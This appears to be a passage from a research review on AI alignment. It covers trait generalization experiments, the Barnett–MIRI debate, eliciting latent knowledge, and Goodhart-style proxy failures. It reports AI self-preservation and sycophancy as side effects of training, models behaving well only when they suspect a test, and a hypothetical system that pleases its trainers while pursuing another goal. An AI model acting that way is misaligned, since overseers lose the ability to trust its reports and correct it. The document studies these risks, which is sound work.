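Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured how training a model on one trait changed its other traits, and included a rough human standard. They trained three models on 24 traits, one at a time, with 50 examples for each. The traits included cooperation, narcissism and a tendency to seek power.

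The effects of training in one model predicted the effects in another well, with a correlation of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5 provided the human standard by recalling how strongly similar traits go together in people. For instance, a generous person is usually agreeable, so training a model to be generous should make it more agreeable. These predictions had a correlation of only 0.32 with the actual effects.

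These figures suggest that models extend a trained trait in ways closer to one another than to the pattern in human personality. That fits the human-difference claim better than the network-disagreement claim, but both figures deserve somewhat less weight. Two of the three models are versions of the same model. Claude supplied the human correlations from memory, and the researchers had to match each model trait with the nearest human one. Correlations across a population also show which traits people tend to have together, not how learning one trait changes a person.

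Besides, much of the agreement had little to do with the trait the researchers trained. Almost any fine-tuning changed a given model in similar ways. One could predict the effect of a training run fairly well (a correlation of 0.58) by averaging the effects of all the others. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to drift back toward how it was before its developers shaped its character.

### Side effects of good traits

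Training on a harmless or desirable trait sometimes strengthened a worrying one. The table lists the largest such effects that Hunter and colleagues found in all three models. One unit is roughly one standard deviation of a trait's scores.

| Trained trait | Trait that also increased | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
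| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
| Ethics based on duties | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Ethics based on virtues | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

Some of these changes make sense in hindsight. A cooperative assistant does what people ask, and some people ask for harmful things, so training on cooperation could make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. But it also made the models less agreeable and less caring toward users, the opposite of what human psychology predicts. Part of the rise in willingness to comply with harmful requests may not come from cooperation, since Qwen3.5-9B became more willing to do so by 0.56 on average whichever trait the researchers trained. They also ran each training only once, and the sample answers for one trait may have contained hints of others.

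Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained language models to be warmer and more empathetic. The models made substantially more errors, agreed with users too readily, and were more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give bad advice. Liu and colleagues also mention a study by Arora and colleagues, in which training models on a variety of good values also made them more flattering.

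People also face this conflict between warmth and honesty. A friend who wants to be kind may avoid saying that a business plan is hopeless. But most people who try to be warmer don't start endorsing conspiracy theories. The models apparently learned a version of warmth that includes agreeing with whatever the user believes. The training examples may have allowed this, because when the user is right, a warm answer usually agrees with them too.

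Good traits can also spread in the way developers hope. Liu and colleagues cite Jagadeesh and colleagues, who found in 2026 that training on specific positive traits improved models' behavior across a variety of tests. Similarly, the misaligned GPT-4o recovered after training on a little correct health advice. So narrow training on good behavior can make a model better in general, or better in one respect and worse in another, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen. When Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the effects, the correlation between its predictions and the actual results was about 0.35 at best.

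### When a model suspects a test

All these experiments measure how models answer researchers' questions, and the results apply to ordinary use only if the models behave the same way there. Leading models now often suspect they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute examines such models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to oversee them are weakening.

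The models that Liu, Hunter and their colleagues trained are much smaller than the leading ones. They may therefore treat questions as tests less often, but they are also a less certain guide to how leading models generalize. Good results from a leading model are hard to interpret. If a developer trains one to be warmer and it then answers questions about conspiracy theories sensibly, the training may have had no side effect, or the model may answer sensibly only when a question looks like a test.

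## Having a concept and acting on it

A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test must have some concept of good behavior, but it doesn't always act on it. So even if a network's value concepts match ours, we don't know whether they control what it does. The gap between having a concept and acting on it became the subject of a long dispute in 2023, after GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, turned out to answer most ethical questions about as sensibly as an ordinary person.

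### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky and two of his colleagues at MIRI, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, more optimistic about alignment. His argument separates three achievements:

- Understanding: a system has learned what people value, although it might lie about this or stay silent.
- Value identification: people can consult a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones.
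- Motivation: a system pursues the outcomes that this function rates highly.

Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand people, and that GPT-4 did not solve the problem of motivation. But he argues that MIRI also presented value identification as hard, and that GPT-4 came close to achieving it, since anyone could describe an outcome to the model and get a reasonable verdict. He expected that developers would soon have models that could judge outcomes about as reliably as a person.

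A year later he put the point more simply. He recalled that around 2015, many people who wrote about AI safety imagined that developers would give a general AI system a fixed goal and that the system would follow it to a literal extreme, for example by making paperclips whatever the consequences. Language models instead usually do what the user meant. This version is harder to dismiss because it is about behavior. Anyone who says that a model merely understands its instructions still has to explain why it usually follows them as intended.

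### What the critics had written

Barnett's main evidence is Yudkowsky's 2007 story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, the mother of a person in a wheelchair is trapped in a burning building. The person has a device that makes any specified outcome happen, but it doesn't take instructions in English, so the person asks for the greatest possible distance between the mother and the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the person rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

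Barnett takes the story to mean that the hard part is getting all our judgments into the wish. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note rejecting the reading that the story shows a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values. He wrote that the story is about how much information human values contain, not about AI, and that this matters because it determines how much developers would have to get a superintelligence to want. The text fits his note, since the device understands nothing. But it also fits Barnett's narrower claim, because the wish fails by not describing what the person values well enough.

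Other early texts are mixed too, and passages in two of them support Barnett. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Soares, warned that a formal specification of human intentions could match them poorly. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the film in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" picture of AI and explained that Mickey's goal had left out other things Mickey cares about.

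But the critics' distinction between understanding human intentions and pursuing them predates GPT-4. Bensinger argued in 2013 that a superintelligence would keep the goal its programmers gave it even after it understood their mistake. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*, the paper that MIRI had announced, states that a system intelligent enough to understand human intentions must still "be purposefully constructed to pursue them." In Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), Yudkowsky wrote that raw cognitive power alone does not prevent a system from having bad goals.

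But they were wrong about timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another writer's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early. Barnett suspects this is why value identification looked so hard to them, since people would have no time to use machines' grasp of language for alignment if machines acquired it only just before becoming superintelligent. Both sides are partly right about the history. MIRI did treat specifying values as a serious difficulty, and language models have reduced it, but MIRI also said early and repeatedly that understanding would not be enough.

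### Why goals may be harder to train than beliefs

In the comments on Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky compared progress in predicting human judgments to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need good bearings, but the lack of them was never the main obstacle.

Bensinger gave a reason for this in the same discussion. He wrote that reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A system that misunderstands people will predict them badly, and the flaw in its reasoning will probably harm its work in other subjects too. But a system can be just as good at astrophysics without valuing human welfare. Good beliefs therefore come with general competence, while developers have to instill good preferences deliberately, and more can go wrong the more complicated those preferences are.

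A reader objected that training can penalize whatever developers choose. If half the examples reward decent behavior, a system with indecent preferences is penalized as much as one with false beliefs. Feedback also becomes more detailed as the system improves, so a system that has learned never to lie can then learn the exceptions. Bensinger replied with the example of a system that only wants to calculate digits of pi but believes that pleasing its trainers will help. It would earn the same rewards as a system with the intended goal, so training could not distinguish between them. Like other cases of goal-environment ambiguity, this example shows only what training might produce, but it differs in that the system also plans around its training.

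Another participant argued that better understanding does not necessarily make the intended goal more likely, because it also makes unintended goals easier to describe. Suppose training favors goals with short descriptions, so each extra bit halves a goal's chances. If the intended goal takes 50 bits to describe in a model's concepts and a proxy takes 45, the odds favor the proxy by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. With better understanding, the descriptions might take only 20 and 15 bits, but the proxy's would still be 5 bits shorter, so the odds would still be 32 to 1.

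Shared concepts make a model more likely to learn the intended goal only if they simplify that goal more than they simplify its rivals. Pretraining on human text might have this effect. People write constantly about being kind and hardly ever about maximizing the approval of the contractors who rate a model's answers, so a model should have a more compact representation of kindness. But telling people what they want to hear is also a familiar idea in human writing, and the flattery that researchers find in trained models suggests that this proxy is a strong rival to the intended goal.

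The line between predicting and preferring is also less clear in a language model than Yudkowsky's comparison implies. When GPT-4 predicts what a helpful assistant would say, its prediction is the answer that helps the user. Vojta Kovarik, who shares much of MIRI's view, said in the discussion that current models do care about our preferences. He worried about whether a powerful system would do so robustly. It would need to have no competing aims, distinguish what people want from what they approve of, and keep doing so when it optimizes much harder. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that users can't talk into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters for inputs and outputs.

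### Aiming a system at a concept

If a system does contain a concept close enough to what its developers want, they still have to make the system pursue that concept and not a similar one. In his 2024 comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky doubted that current machine learning can robustly aim a system in any direction its developers choose, even if the system has a fairly compact version of the right concept.

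Wentworth largely agreed. He replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim a system reliably either, so this probably wasn't where they disagreed. His hopes depend on other techniques and on whatever kind of AI comes after today's. One such technique is a proposal he calls "retargeting the search". If a system finds plans by a general search process that takes a goal as input, researchers could locate that input and replace it with the system's own concept of what they want. They wouldn't have to convey the goal by examples, but they would need to be able to find the search process and recognize the concept.

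Yudkowsky also doubts that the training data contains the best target. He would not want a model's predictions of human moral talk to control a superintelligence. He would prefer it to value having little impact or accepting correction, but he says that people don't have these values, so models can't learn them from human life. A reader answered that people write about such ideas all the time, and that accepting correction is mostly an elaboration of doing what certain people say. The reader is right that models can learn the idea from text, but Yudkowsky's original problem was whether training can make the idea govern a system's choices.

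In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution that training can't give an AI system the goals its developers intend, at least with anything like current methods. Natural selection favored human ancestors who sought energy-rich food. This produced a taste for sweetness, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, training a system to be helpful may give it drives that lead to helpfulness during training but that a superintelligence could satisfy better without people. The book concludes that such a system would kill everyone.

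Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are the best-known defenders of the opposite view. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope rejects the comparison with evolution because evolution shaped the brain's learning process and its sense of reward but did not supervise what each person learned. People came to love modern sweets by eating them and finding them rewarding. Developers, by contrast, adjust a network directly in response to what it does, and can avoid rewarding behavior they don't want.

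Belrose and Pope's essay *AI Is Easy to Control* adds that developers can read and change every weight in a network, which nobody can do with a human brain. They can also test copies of the same system in thousands of controlled conditions. Training acts on the whole network, so no part is shielded where a secret plan could persist without improving performance. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent.

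Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, is much more pessimistic. He points out that a person can harbor a secret desire for years without acting on it, and millions of other thoughts don't necessarily erase it. The argument about secret plans therefore fails for human brains, and might fail for AI systems that learn more as brains do. Belrose replied that his and Pope's case covers any system whose developers optimize its internals directly. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, agrees that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but says that having access is far from understanding what the weights do, and that research on this is slow.

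The experiments on trained values partly support each side. Developers can change a model's behavior with remarkably little data, as the quick recovery of the misaligned GPT-4o showed. This is good evidence that training affects what models pursue. But the same experiments produced side effects that nobody had predicted, so training's influence is strong but imprecise.

### The truth or what a person would say

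Barnett's plan of consulting a model about which outcomes are good works only if the model reports its real assessment. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem, eliciting latent knowledge, as how to train a system to report what it knows, including facts its trainers can't check. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its operator raw laser scanner readings, from which the drone can work out an object's shape but the operator can't.

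Their model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels could likewise become an honest reporter, whose answers reflect its own assessment of the code, or an "evaluation simulator", whose answers predict what the engineer would believe. Suppose both kinds of model understand code perfectly and each judges the same 100 programs. The table shows how many of their answers would match the labels.

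| Labels in training | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer overlooks three subtle bugs | 97 | 100 |
| The engineer mislabels three programs by random slips | 97 | 97 |
| Every label is right | 100 | 100 |

If the engineer's labeling mistakes are predictable, training favors the simulator, because it can learn which bugs the engineer overlooks. Random mistakes don't give it this advantage. If every label is correct, the two models differ only after training, on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

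Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that is fully capable by the standard of the reward is a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, training may still produce a simulator. This second theorem is their impossibility result, and it depends on several assumptions:

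- The reward depends only on the evaluator's best guess about the right answer.
- The training procedure is indifferent among all systems that are fully capable in the training conditions.
- The system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
- The system is not mistaken about what it observes.
- An honest answer is the one that the system considers most likely.

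The theorem about predictable mistakes also requires that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward, and that different conditions call for different answers.

The result rules out a guarantee of honest reporting, but it doesn't establish how likely a simulator is. Developers have the best hope of escaping the second assumption, because real training procedures favor some solutions over others. They might favor the honest reporter, which needs a model of the code but not of the engineer. But a language model has already learned a great deal about what people believe, so imitating the engineer may require little further learning. Developers could also reward a system partly for its internal activity rather than for its answers alone, but they would have to recognize its beliefs in that activity.

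The third assumption, the most revealing for Dreyfus's objection, is that the system shares all the relevant concepts with its developers, which is more than the natural abstractions hypothesis implies. Even then, the system could be dishonest. Friedl and colleagues say that without this assumption it is hard even to define an honest answer, since the question might refer to something missing from the system's picture of the world.

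They also prove that if a system is capable enough and has enough information to work out the truth, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Correct labels therefore reward honesty, but they reward the simulator equally. With less information, honest answers and true ones can differ. For example, a soccer referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time will occasionally make an honest but false call.

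The same ambiguity arises when we ask about outcomes instead of code. A model trained on people's ratings could report which outcomes are good or which ones people would rate as good. Whether code has a bug doesn't depend on what the engineer believes. But for observer-dependent concepts such as fairness, there may be no right answer apart from what people would say after careful thought, which would make it harder to state what the honest reporter should report.

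### Choosing the best of many

In a related reply to Barnett, Soares did not dispute that GPT-4 could handle ethical dilemmas nearly as well as people. He said the hard part is finding concepts that remain worth pursuing when a powerful system optimizes for them. This raises the question of how much a slightly wrong concept matters when a system uses it to choose among many options.

Suppose that each option has a true value, and that the system sees only a proxy:

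proxy = true value + error

Suppose an option's proxy score is its true value plus an error, and that value and error are independent and each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Error then accounts for half of the variation in the proxy. Options with a proxy score of 4 have an average true value of 2, because value and error contribute equally, on average, to a high score.

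Let m be the average true value of the best of n options, which is what a system choosing by true value would get. Adding an independent error of equal size stretches the bell curve by √2, so the highest proxy score averages √2 × m. Half of that is true value:

(√2 × m) / 2 = m / √2 ≈ 0.71 × m

Choosing by the proxy therefore gains about 71 percent of what choosing by true value would, however many options there are. The figure falls to 45 percent if the errors are twice as large as the values, but more options still lead to better choices.

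The result changes completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning enormous errors are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. Suppose the probability that an error exceeds x is 1/x for any x above 1, so one error in 1,000 is larger than 1,000. The table gives the average true value of the chosen option.

| Number of options | Choosing by true value | Proxy with bell-curve errors | Proxy with heavy-tailed errors |
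|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 0.000002 |

Among 1,000 options, the largest error is usually above 1,000, while the true values seldom exceed 3. The option with the highest proxy score is therefore the one with the largest error, and its true value is no better than average. Searching through more options makes this worse.

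In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a similar result for the way developers train language models. A reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, scores the language model's answers, and a penalty discourages the language model from moving far from its original behavior. If the reward model's errors are independent of true value and not heavy-tailed, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the language model can get an extremely high reward while barely changing its overall behavior and without becoming more useful.

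### Goods that the proxy leaves out

In these examples the worst that a bad proxy can do is to waste the search, because its errors have nothing to do with true value. A proxy can do more harm if it omits something that competes with what it measures. Imagine a system that divides 100 units of water between farms and a wetland. People value both, with diminishing returns:

true value = ln(farm water) + ln(wetland water)

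The system's proxy counts only the harvest, so it keeps moving water to the farms.

| Farm water | Wetland water | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

At first the change is an improvement, so the proxy would appear to work well in a test that ended at 50 units. After that, each gain for the farms is smaller than the loss to the wetland, and the true value falls without limit as the wetland's share approaches zero.

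Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved this for a general class of cases in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their system has limited resources, and its proxy omits at least one of the things people value. Under certain conditions on how these things trade off, optimizing the proxy eventually makes people worse off than they were at the start, with no limit on the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest limiting how much the system may change things its goal doesn't mention, and letting people update the goal as they see the results. In the example, a rule that the wetland must keep at least 40 units would hold the true value at 7.78, close to the best possible, but someone would have to think of the wetland to write that rule.

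The same problem occurs in the story of the burning building. In any rescue that a person would consider, the mother is safer the farther she is from the building, but the device searches far beyond those rescues.

### What today's systems resemble

Kwa and colleagues tested several reward models and found them consistent with errors that are not heavy-tailed. This is fairly reassuring, though they warn that future sources of reward might be different.

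The assumption that errors are independent of true value seems less safe. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, the large model's score rose and then fell. Independent bell-curve errors would not produce a decline. The pattern looks more like the water example, in which the last gains on the proxy reduce what it was supposed to measure. Models that became warmer but less accurate may be a mild case of this, since training rewarded warmth without protecting accuracy.

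Most language models also don't yet optimize very hard in conversation. Developers usually keep them close to ordinary human writing, where a proxy and the true value mostly agree. This helps explain why Barnett saw so few disastrously literal readings, and why his observation is weaker evidence about systems that search through huge numbers of plans. KataGo's blind spot and adversarial examples show that a targeted search can find cases where a network's judgment is badly wrong, even if they almost never occur by chance.

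Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position between the two camps. Image networks classify pictures in ways that are not quite human, and adversarial examples can fool them, but they are reliable enough for many uses, including some outside their training conditions. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems with alien motivations might be safe in a similar way, and is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares. But a classifier only handles the pictures it is given, while a capable agent can search for the unusual options that its own standard rates most highly. When smarter-than-human systems have alien motivations, Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down chances to take power, and argues that people who have to do so should move to a different arrangement as quickly as possible.
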